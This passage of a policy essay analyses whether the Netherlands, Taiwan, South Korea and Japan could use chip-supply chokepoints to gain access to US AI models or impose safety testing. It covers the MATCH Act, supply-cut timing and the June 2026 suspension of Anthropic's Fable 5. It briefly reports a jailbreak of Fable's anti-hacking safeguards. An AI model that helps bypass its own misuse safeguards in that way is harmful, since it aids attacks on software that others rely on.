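The same events also contain evidence that the Dutch had some leverage, a reading Dylan sets out and then rejects. The American controls of October 2022 put American toolmakers at a disadvantage and hurt Lam Research most. They also dealt with an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition equipment was helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV machines. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, said at the time that allies kept asking Washington to have "skin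 in the game", and called the controls a down payment. One former official described the controls as a bet that the Dutch would agree fairly quickly.

The Dutch also gained time. Five months passed between the January 2023 deal and the first Dutch controls, and ASML kept shipping for months after that. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch, because it let them tell Beijing that Washington had coerced them.

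Dylan replies that the United States would not have adopted the 2022 controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking, and that the two governments had agreed the whole timetable in advance. The point about the controls is persuasive, although the Dutch may still have influenced when Washington introduced them and how it presented them. The point about the timetable is weaker, because the Dutch may have used what leverage they had to bargain for a slow timetable before agreeing to it.

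The surge in shipments is poor evidence for leverage. Washington had the licences revoked soon after it learned of them, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, raised the matter with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023. The amount ASML had sold surprised even the Dutch government. According to one US official, Wennink blamed the Dutch government when the Americans complained, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink the same month. To make supply depend on safety testing, a government would need to know much more about its company's deliveries than the Dutch government did.

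Interviewees on both sides recognised that control of ASML mattered. They also credited the Dutch with a small group of very capable officials, close cooperation with the company and Rutte's personal attention. Such influence could help a government negotiate the timing and details of something Washington already wants. To impose a safety condition, the Dutch would have to make Washington accept something it didn't want, and they did nothing close to that in the 2022 to 2024 record.

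Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, make a broader argument for European leverage: the United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China, so it has something to lose by mistreating the Dutch. Casteels accepts this logic but objects that export control is a national power under EU law, so Washington can deal with the Dutch government alone. It would also be much harder for the Netherlands to replace American markets and components than for the United States to do without Dutch consent.

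### Three conditions for leverage

From this case Dylan derives three conditions that a middle power must meet to have meaningful leverage:

- It controls an asset that the leading power cannot easily replace.
- Losing access to the asset would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
- It can withstand vertical or horizontal escalation, at least for the period that matters.

The Netherlands clearly meets the requirement of having an asset that is hard to replace. The most discussed alternative to EUV is nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it. The stamps wear out too quickly, and Canon has not solved the problem despite years of investment. Researchers have also proposed printing with many electron beams at once and using materials that arrange themselves into patterns, but neither is ready to replace EUV for the most advanced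 chips.

A long halt to EUV deliveries would probably cost the United States more money than the Netherlands, since it would hold back Nvidia, Apple, the hyperscalers and everyone who buys from them. But the Netherlands could easily lose more relative to the size of its economy. The EUV machines that ASML sold in 2025 were worth over $10 billion at their starting price, and the company could not make up the loss at home, because Europe provided less than 1% of its revenue that year. The relative loss probably matters more in bargaining, because it determines how soon voters and companies demand an end to the dispute. The Netherlands could reduce its loss by delaying only a few machines, but this would also reduce the pressure on Washington.

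The Netherlands is the least able to withstand escalation. It would have to protect ASML's supply of American parts and the company's sales outside the United States while coping with any US action on tariffs and defence. One of Dylan's interviewees doubted that the Dutch could win such an exchange.

Dylan's qualification about "the period that matters" gives the coalition's supporters a partial reply, because the length of that period depends on the demand. A government might need to hold out for only a few months to delay one model's release by 30 days, but stopping the development of superintelligence would require holding out for as long as anyone might build it. The Netherlands is therefore closer to having enough leverage for a small demand than for a large one, although Washington could keep retaliating after a short dispute ended.

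### The MATCH Act

The Biden administration chose not to use its strongest legal tool against the Dutch. A bipartisan bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would take that choice away from future administrations. The bill, introduced in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Casteels adds that the American rule would then cover any machine with a single American component or piece of software, which means nearly everything ASML builds.

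The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), described the drafts to parliament in June. Officials would by default refuse every licence application for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern. This conflicts with EU practice, which treats countries alike and judges each application separately. The House and the Senate were working on different texts, both aimed at partner countries that make "chokepoint" technology. Holding a chokepoint has thus given Congress a reason to restrict the Dutch.

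The restrictions on servicing could do as much damage as those on sales. ASML might need a licence to maintain machines that Chinese customers already own. The minister was asked whether this would force the company to break its contracts, and said the effect would depend on the detailed rules and any exemptions (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, official record). Chinese sales and servicing brought ASML €27 billion over the previous three years (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

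The Dutch government responded mainly by lobbying. Its prime minister, foreign minister and trade minister raised the bill when the Dutch king and queen visited the United States in the spring, and Sjoerdsma returned to Washington in June. That month Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that one of their EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied this and said it could account for every machine it had installed. Casteels pointed out in July that the Dutch had sent a delegation to argue against the bill rather than apply any pressure of their own. When members of parliament asked which Dutch or European instruments could protect companies from American law, Sjoerdsma said that EU law offered several, but he refused to speculate about using any of them.

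In September Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of finding a solution with the American government, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten rekent op oplossing voor dreigende restricties ASML* (2026). By November the bill was gaining support in Washington. Stanciuc links this to press reports about contacts between Nvidia's former chief executive and a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. That scandal, over which the Dutch had no influence, shows how quickly American politics can change the terms on which an ally's company does business.

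The Dutch position hardened in response. The foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass, as Quell reports. Nearly every party at the debate backed a motion asking Congress to reject the bill in its current form, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026).

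Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", but also offered Washington closer coordination. Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Zeiss warned of disruption to global chip supply chains.

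Talk of countermeasures began at about the same time. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that the EU was preparing for a possible confrontation behind its show of unity. The EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change EU policy. But a majority of member governments must first agree that coercion is taking place. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper from November 2026, argues that political hesitation at this stage blocks the instrument before anyone proposes a countermeasure. Only six of the EU's 27 governments, including the Dutch, publicly opposed the bill at the ministers' meeting.

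The MATCH Act dispute is in some ways a better test of Dutch leverage than the earlier negotiations. The Dutch government openly opposes what Washington wants, most of its parliament supports it, and its most important company is under threat. Yet in public it has relied on visits, letters and European support, and has not threatened to withhold EUV machines. If it will not threaten a supply cut to protect ASML's sales, it seems unlikely to threaten one over the testing of American AI models. The coalition's supporters could answer that the danger they see from AI is a much stronger reason to risk such a threat than lost sales to China. The Dutch also have wider European backing in this dispute than a single government could count on, although so far the other members have not had to give up anything to provide it.

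The bill's supporters in Congress want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which legislators expected to take up in December. The Dutch parliament's trade committee took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress to warn that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). On 4 December Jetten called the bill extremely unwise and unnecessary and announced that the cabinet would send its own letter, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). Congress had still not settled the matter on 7 December, when The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reported that Sjoerdsma was travelling urgently to Washington that week in a last attempt to stop the bill.

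## The case for using the leverage to secure access, or holding it in reserve

The Dutch government's reluctance to threaten a supply cut over the MATCH Act may be wise. Several analysts who value chokepoints would save such a threat for a worse emergency, or trade continued supply for something their own countries can use. Most of them worry above all that Washington will cut allies off from the best American AI models, as it did for 18 days in June 2026.

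### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic's best models at the time were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos for the general public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to impose a licence requirement on one company without issuing a general rule. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

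To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so foreign customers lost only the newest generation.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

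The department later allowed a release to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and customers began to regain access on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) adds that it remained unclear what the company had changed. In the same weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the US government's request. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

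Allies were probably not the target. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay from the days after the shutdown, describes them as collateral damage of a domestic cybersecurity decision, for which export controls were the strongest tool available at short notice. This was one observer's early reading, but it fits the terms of the order, which treated all foreigners alike. Close cooperation did not protect allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model with everyone else. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had announced Mythos access for governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before the order.

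The suspension also worked rather like a safety condition. A government withheld something a frontier developer needed, and within three weeks the developer accepted security commitments. But Washington has direct jurisdiction over Anthropic, and its order stopped sales of a finished product overnight. The four holders would have to act through several other companies, and would slow only the developer's future growth. It is also unclear how much safety Washington obtained, since the commitments are not public in any detail.

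### Supplies in exchange for access

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argue that the value of a chokepoint depends on how AI develops. They sort possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", which is how far the leading systems outperform open-source models and other low-cost substitutes. They call the combination of fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". In it, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because developers have learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States also keeps its lead in chips and pulls rapidly away from China.

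In that world Washington has the means and the motive to ration its best models. As the models' military and hacking abilities grow, security agencies press for tighter limits, and allies lobby for a privileged tier of access. Winter-Levy thinks the best option for some middle powers may be a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. Chokepoints are useful in almost every future the paper considers, and most useful where AI most threatens a country's economic and political standing. If cheap models were nearly as good as the best ones, a cut-off would do less harm and access would be worth a smaller concession.

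Leicht would try to secure access mainly by integrating allied economies with the American AI industry. Allied countries would adopt American models widely, attract American investment and sign access deals. Governments would not need to make threats, because the two sides would depend on each other and a cut-off would hurt both. Leicht admits that an administration that acts on personal loyalties and immediate domestic concerns may not respond to economic incentives at all.

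The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks the strategy would make Europe's position worse. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she objects to proposals that Europe should "beg for access" by offering hyperscalers permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks. She is replying to a later version of Leicht's argument, which would combine American models with European industrial data and expertise. Her objection applies most strongly to countries that can offer only building sites and customers. The four holders already supply things American developers cannot easily replace, so they would still have something to withhold. They would also have more to lose, since each hospital or ministry that came to rely on an American model would suffer if Washington withdrew it.

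Before the suspension, Forethought proposed a more explicit trade. Allies would keep supplying chips and support the United States against China. In return, their companies would be able to buy frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access. Forethought expects AI companies to like this because it would give them a larger market. It also suggests that allies host secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access, and buy large stakes in the companies once they go public.

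If Washington refused, the allies would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what governments would currently consider. The threat would also be hard to carry out. American export rules can forbid the sale of ASML's machines to China, and Taiwan could hardly offer to strengthen a government that claims the island.

The threat to turn to China also depends on China having models worth switching to. Forethought thinks it is unclear which country will develop superintelligence first. But in Winter-Levy's Chokepoint World, Chinese systems are quickly falling behind, so allies that turned to China would get much weaker models. The threat would be weakest in the scenario where access matters most. It would be stronger in a close race, but Washington would then have strong reason to treat an ally that made the threat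 as an enemy.

Even if allies secured access, they might not keep it. Once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need allied chips and could withdraw access without fear of a supply cut. Forethought's answer is a "kill switch" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. It presents this as an option for much later, after governments have grasped what is at stake. The need for such a remedy shows that control over chip supply would give allies little protection if the United States stopped needing their chips.

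### The threat as a deterrent

Sim and colleagues, writing for the Tony Blair Institute in April 2026, would use a chokepoint even more sparingly. ASML is their example of "leverage as deterrence," in which a government keeps its leverage within a coalition of allies and uses it to discourage hostile acts, not as a routine weapon.

One reason to hold the leverage in reserve is that each use encourages customers to look for substitutes. American export controls are part of why China has worked so hard to make its own chips, and a supply cut against American buyers could have the same effect in the United States. ASML is also vulnerable because it has very few customers for its best machines and relies on their data to keep improving the machines. Sim and colleagues think that losing one of its main markets could, in the extreme, destroy ASML. They add that no free-market government has worked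 out how to direct a private firm in this kind of contest, and that if the Dutch succeeded, founders might start future companies elsewhere.

Deterrence is also easier than extracting a new commitment. If an ally warns Washington not to cut off its access, Washington can comply by doing nothing, and nobody need know that it gave way. To meet a safety condition, an American developer would have to change its behaviour publicly at a foreign government's demand. An ally that expects only one good chance to use its leverage therefore has some reason to save it for deterrence.

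But the June suspension shows how an unspoken deterrent can fail. If Leicht is right that American officials hardly considered their allies, ASML and TSMC did not affect the decision. A chokepoint could deter a cut-off only if Washington knew beforehand which act would trigger a supply cut. A holder that announced such a trigger would give up some of the discretion that Sim and colleagues want it to keep, and would look weak if it did not respond to a brief, accidental suspension like the one in June.

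Leicht describes one case in which open threats would make sense. Allied democracies might decide they could no longer rely on American models and build their own frontier model. Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, of which $275–300 billion would go on about three million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them. Washington could stop the project by blocking the sale of those chips. The coalition would respond by restricting EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield".

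Leicht thinks the shield is more promising than the usual talk of using ASML as leverage, because every member would already be committed to the project and because the threat would also target Nvidia. Nvidia needs those inputs and wants many customers, so it might lobby Washington to let the sales go ahead. The demand is also modest, since the United States would only have to keep allowing exports. It might do so if it thought the allied project was bound to fail.

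Leicht still rates the shield as highly risky. It would use up some of the allies' best leverage, leaving them less to secure access to American models. The likely membership also weakens it. Leicht's core group is the EU, Canada and Australia, with doubts about whether Japan or South Korea would reliably join. Of the four holders, only the Netherlands would be a member from the start. If even a request to keep selling chips is this hard to enforce, a demand that American developers delay their products would be harder still, because it is a bigger demand and Nvidia would have less reason to help.

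Cost is also an obstacle. According to Brookings, another Washington think tank, analysts expect five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, and no coalition of middle powers could match that. Leicht considers such comparisons misleading, because the project would not have to serve billions of users while training its first models, but still expects no government to pay for it. guywj replied in *The Future's Not Set* that an honest account of the cost could inadvertently become a case for doing nothing.

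### Why access and safety compete

Allies would most need access, and have most reason to want safety conditions, if progress were fast and the American lead were large. Losing access would then do them more damage, and an untested American model could do more harm before anyone else understood it. A government would have to choose under pressure between demanding access and demanding safety conditions.

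Access and safety conditions also conflict directly. If a new American model has to spend 30 days with outside testers, allied companies wait those 30 days too. In June, an ally that called for the return of Fable was in effect asking Washington to relax a security measure, whether or not the measure was justified. A week into the suspension, Kaufmann (2026) wrote in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* that the episode had made access to AI models a matter of national security. A government that takes this view will find it hard to argue for holding the next model back.

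A supplier can attach several demands to a threat to cut supply, but the other side can choose which to grant. Suppose Taiwan held back processors until Washington guaranteed access to new models and accepted outside testing. Washington could offer the guarantee and refuse the testing. To hold out for testing alone, Taiwan would have to keep losing sales and facing retaliation, and would risk the access it had just been offered, so its own companies would urge it to settle.

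American developers want foreign customers, so they have a commercial reason to support an ally's demand for access and to oppose a testing requirement that would delay their sales. Leicht argues that resisting foreign rules on AI is an easy win for American politicians, and that American safety advocates already face accusations of importing European regulation. On this view, a foreign safety demand could fail and also make safety laws harder to pass in the United States. Leicht also objects that such a demand would use an ally's scarce leverage for a benefit the whole world would share.

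An access deal could also rule out a safety condition later. Under Forethought's bargain, the allies promise to keep supplying chips in exchange for access to models. If Taiwan then stopped a shipment because a developer had released an untested model, it would be breaking the deal, and Washington could withdraw access. Taiwanese companies might depend heavily on the models by then, so the government would be more exposed to American pressure than before it signed.

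Forethought's plan includes a safety demand, but at a later stage. If the allies saw the United States heading for total dominance, they would first demand a pause or slowdown in AI development. Forethought expects that Washington might refuse, because a pause means giving up a great deal if the risk of losing control of AI seems low. The allies would then ask for superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack them or override their sovereignty. But the allies' leverage shrinks the longer they wait, as Forethought itself warns, so they would make the larger demand when they were least able to enforce it. Forethought therefore advises them to start pressing now for smaller steps, such as seeing the specifications for how AI systems used by the US government should behave.

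### Safety terms inside an access deal

Those specifications are one demand that an access deal could include. A government that buys a model for its ministries could ask for the developer's test results, reports of serious incidents and prompt notice of any new way around the safeguards. This would have been useful in June. Anthropic says that officials gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and foreign governments about to use Mythos had good reason to want to know whether the flaw was real.

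Developers would probably concede this kind of information without much pressure. Britain holds no chokepoint comparable to ASML or TSMC, yet its AI Security Institute took part in weeks of tests on Fable's safeguards before the launch. A holder could ask for the same role for its own testers without threatening a supply cut. Washington might see some benefit, since it was worried about the same safeguards. But the British testers could not stop the release or keep the model available afterwards, and neither could a holder that had only a right to information.

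Dependence on a model also gives a buyer a stake in its safety. A country whose banks and hospitals run on an American system will suffer if hackers subvert that system or it fails unexpectedly. It is less clear how far this would lead the buyer to support stricter conditions, because buyers want convenience as well as reliability. Many of Fable's users complained that its safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic says that keeping customer data for 30 days, which helps it investigate jailbreaks, hurts it with customers. Buyers also have less reason to worry about a model that the developer uses only inside the company, although some of the most serious risks could begin there.

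Good access might also remove the motive for a supply cut. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht suggested that middle powers with poor prospects in an AI-driven economy might try to slow AI progress. Leicht wants to avoid this because it would destabilise the world at a critical moment. For supporters of the coalition that Alfour and colleagues propose, however, these discontented countries are possible members, and every satisfactory access deal would leave fewer of them.

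Leicht leaves open one way that pursuing access could later serve safety. Middle powers that first grew stronger by pursuing their own interests might later have real influence over how the superpowers develop AI. To exert that influence through the chip supply, a holder would need an access deal that did not promise unconditional supply. It could, for example, agree to keep exporting only while American developers submitted new models to joint testing. American negotiators would notice such a clause at once, and the holder would have to decide how much access to give up to keep it.

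## How soon a supply cut would hurt each side

A holder that wanted access to American models, or outside testing of them, would have to keep up a supply cut long enough to change someone's mind. Its own companies would lose sales from the first day. American developers would lose nothing at first, because their installed chips would keep running. They would then lose growth in computing power, which matters a great deal to companies that expect to have several times as much of it each year.

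### What a halt in new chips would cost

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total computing power of all chips sold grows at the same rate. Epoch's figures fit this pattern, since Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth in total computing capacity at a factor of 2.6 a year.

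Suppose that all new supply stops for T months. On trend, computing power would have multiplied by 2<sup>T/9</sup> in that time. Without new chips it stays where it was, so it falls short of the trend by:

shortfall = 1 − 2<sup>−T/9</sup>

This gives about 7% after one month, 21% after three, 37% after six and 60% after a year. It assumes that growth would otherwise have been steady, that nobody retires any chips and that no new ones arrive. T starts when deliveries to data centres stop, which may be months after a government stops exports.

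If deliveries then return to their old path, the missing chips become a smaller share of the growing total, so the shortfall halves every nine months. A supplier that kept making and storing chips during the cut could later close most of the gap as fast as buyers could install them. A partial cut has a proportionally smaller effect. If both Korean memory makers stopped for six months and Micron still supplied a fifth of the usual HBM, computing power would end up about 30% below trend.

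Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is already slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. If computing power doubled every 12 months instead of nine, the shortfall would be 29% after six months and 50% after a year. Growth is also uneven. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, in a single quarter of 2026. A halt during a jump like that would leave Google with a larger shortfall than the formula gives.

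The loss could be greater for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. At that pace, six months without new chips would leave companies with less than half the capacity they expected.

Frontier developers are also growing faster than the industry as a whole. Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If computing power rose in line with spending, a six-month halt would leave Anthropic with half the computing power it had planned. But Anthropic could outbid other customers for existing chips, so smaller AI companies and ordinary cloud users would probably run short first.

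The industry has little spare computing capacity. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Some chips may be waiting in storage for electricity, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of his own company in late 2025. But TSMC has sent staff to check construction and power supplies at American data centres, and said in October 2026 that the cloud companies were well prepared, according to Zhang (2026), *台积电法说会*, a transcript of its earnings call. If new chips go straight into service, there is no reserve to draw on during a supply cut.

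The United States starts with a large lead over China. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If American capacity froze and China's kept doubling every nine months, China would need just over two years to catch up. A cut of a few months would therefore leave most of that lead intact, although American officials would cite China as a reason to resist.

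### How long each cut would take to reach a data centre

A cut reaches American data centres only after buyers have used up their stocks and the goods already in production have moved down the supply chain. An advanced wafer takes roughly three to four months to process. Packaging and testing take another month or two, as does building the chips into servers and installing them. HBM takes more than six months to make, from blank wafer to finished stack. The delays in the table are rough sums of these times, and buyers who saw a dispute coming could lengthen the delays by stockpiling.

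| Cut | Stocks | Production still ahead | Delay before data centres run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished processors from Taiwan | A few weeks at server makers | 1–2 months | 1–3 months |
| HBM from South Korea | A few weeks at packaging plants | 2–4 months | 2–5 months |
| Materials from Japan | 1–3 months at chipmakers | 2–8 months | 3–11 months |
| Servicing of Dutch machines | Perhaps 1–3 months of spare parts | 2–8 months | 3–11 months |
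| New Dutch machines | None needed, since existing machines keep running | 11–14 months, including installation | About a year, after which growth slows |

TSMC had 82 days of inventory at the end of September 2026, according to Zhang. That stock would give American buyers little protection from a Taiwanese cut, because it includes materials and half-finished wafers, and most of it would be in Taiwan. Only the chips that had already reached server plants abroad would help. Taipei could also let TSMC keep producing and hold the finished processors, which would make the cut easy to reverse.

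A cut in Korean memory would take somewhat longer to have an effect because the memory goes through packaging in Taiwan first. But if Seoul ordered its companies to stop making HBM, rather than keep making it and store it, the damage would last much longer than the order because buyers would wait at least six months after production restarted for the first new stacks.

The range for Japanese materials is wide because the timing depends on what Japan withholds. If Japan withheld all photoresist, wafers at every stage of production would get stuck once stocks ran out, since each layer needs a fresh coat. If it withheld only the EUV type, wafers that had finished their EUV layers could still be completed. Photoresist degrades within months, so a chipmaker cannot stockpile years' worth of it, as it could with blank wafers.

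A cut in Dutch machines would take the longest to hurt American developers. A new EUV machine takes around six months to install and test before it prints wafers for sale, and a missing machine doesn't reduce the output of existing ones. If, a year after the cut, the lack of machines kept the supply of new chips level when it would otherwise have doubled every nine months, American computing power would be about 24% below trend after one year of level supply and 55% below after two. These figures are probably too high, because TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, shifting production between generations and getting more wafers out of existing plants. Better chip designs also add computing power without new machines.

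Withdrawing service would work faster, because some repairs still need ASML's engineers. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle in the EUV light source. Machines would fail one by one as parts wore out, so the loss of output would be hard to predict. Press reports in 2024 said that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely, which would remove most of the delay before factories lost output. But shutting down the machines in Taiwan and South Korea would hurt those countries months before it affected an American data centre.

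### What each holder would lose

A cut by Taiwan would take effect fastest, but Taiwan also has the most money at stake. TSMC (2026) attributes about 76% of its revenue for the first half of the year, NT$1.82 trillion of NT$2.40 trillion, to customers with American headquarters. This includes Apple's phone chips, so a cut limited to AI chips would affect less revenue. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter was $46.7 billion, and 68% came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors. A hold on every AI processor would therefore delay at most about $11 billion of sales a month, and a hold on one hyperscaler's orders would delay much less.

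TSMC itself could survive a supply cut for more than a year. Its cash and securities, about $126 billion at the end of September, would cover its running costs and record investment programme for that long even if its American customers paid nothing. But it might have to return some of the NT$234 billion (about $7 billion) that customers had paid in advance to reserve capacity.

The losses would be harder for Taiwan as a whole to bear. TSMC's third-quarter operating profit equalled about an eighth of Taiwan's quarterly GDP at its 2025 level, so a long interruption would also affect tax revenue, pensions and the stock market.

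A short hold would cost much less than these figures suggest, because most sales would be delayed rather than lost. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang expected in early 2026 to sell at least $1 trillion of the company's two latest generations of chips through 2027 and still fall short of demand. Buyers facing that shortage would still want the chips a month later. They might also start looking for another supplier, but the cost of that would appear only after several years.

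South Korea's exposure is similar. American customers bought 66.9 trillion won of SK hynix's products in 2025, or 69% of its sales, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Earned 66 Trillion Won in U.S. Last Year*. The company has since grown much larger. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 60.5 trillion won on sales of 79.3 trillion won in the second quarter. That profit equaled roughly 9% of South Korea's quarterly GDP at its 2025 level, and it doesn't include Samsung's memory profits.

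With margins this high, SK Hynix could get through several bad months without financial trouble. It could also move some production to ordinary memory, which is scarce too. But the company has signed multi-year supply agreements with about 10 key customers, and a government order to stop deliveries would put these at risk. It also has many new American shareholders. SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share sale, offered 177.9 million depositary shares, worth about $28 billion at the latest Korean share price. Those investors would lose money in a supply cut and want both governments to end it.

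A Dutch cut would mainly cost ASML sales in Asia rather than in the United States, where it earned only about an eighth of its 2025 revenue. EUV machines brought in roughly a third of ASML's total revenue that year, and servicing and upgrades about a quarter. The Dutch economy depends less on ASML than Taiwan's does on TSMC, since ASML's operating profit is about 1% of Dutch GDP. A cut would also hurt ASML's suppliers, particularly those around Veldhoven.

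Japan could cause the most damage for the smallest loss of sales. The photoresist maker Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had sales of about ¥200 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.03% of Japanese GDP. TSMC earns more than 30 times as much in one quarter. Most of Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's customers have their factories in Asia, so the company sells little directly to American buyers. The Japanese government could compensate the firm for every lost sale with little effect on the national budget. TSMC and the Korean memory makers would lose much more because their factories would be idle.

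### American factories that could fill the gap

TSMC has made chips of the 5-nanometre generation in Arizona since late 2024. It originally planned that factory for 20,000 wafers a month, which is probably less than a tenth of what it makes in Taiwan of that generation or newer. TSMC has finished construction of a second Arizona factory and expects it to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. After production and assembly, those chips would reach data centres in large numbers in 2028.

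TSMC has added $100 billion to its Arizona investment, enough for four or more plants for chipmaking and packaging, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's July call. By October it was also looking at sites in Texas and discussing a partnership with Terafab, a factory project linked to Elon Musk. But Taiwan will probably keep most of TSMC's capacity for years. The company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants there over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, and it is expanding its newest 2-nanometre production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.

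Wafers made at TSMC's Arizona factory may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, as did Nvidia's first advanced AI wafer from the factory, unveiled in October 2025. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that packaging capacity remained short and that competitors who added more would help it sell wafers. Intel can do some of this work in the United States, so it could replace TSMC sooner in packaging than in manufacturing.

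Intel also began volume production of its most advanced chips in Arizona in 2025, mainly for its own products. Samsung is building a factory for advanced processors in Taylor, Texas, and agreed in July 2025 to make $16.5 billion worth of chips there for Tesla. Neither company could quickly take over Nvidia's orders from TSMC, because engineers design a chip around one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another usually takes more than a year. The Taylor plant would not replace Samsung's HBM either, because it will make processors rather than memory.

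American memory production is further behind. Micron said in December 2025 that it expected the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027, and its planned site in New York will take until about 2030. SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, due in 2028. Lee writes in *US chip strategy can’t succeed without South Korea* (2026) that the US government has resisted another possible SK Hynix investment, worth $45 billion, in New York. SK Hynix wanted to pay for part of it by expanding a plant in Dalian, China, with American equipment, but the Commerce Department was reluctant to allow the equipment transfers. US policy towards China is therefore slowing a project that would make the United States less dependent on South Korea.

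From about 2028, Intel, Micron, Samsung and TSMC factories in the United States would weaken a Taiwanese or Korean threat to cut off chips. They would not weaken a Dutch threat, because they need ASML's machines too. They also need Japanese materials, or substitutes that the companies' engineers have tested and approved.

### How South Korea adapted to Japan's controls

Japan has already restricted supplies of chip materials to an American ally. On 1 July 2019 it announced new controls on three materials that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays: photoresist for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the etching chemical hydrogen fluoride, and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. From 4 July Japanese exporters needed a separate licence for each shipment, and approval could take around 90 days. The Japanese government said it was worried about the security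 of its exports. Many in South Korea saw the controls as punishment for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

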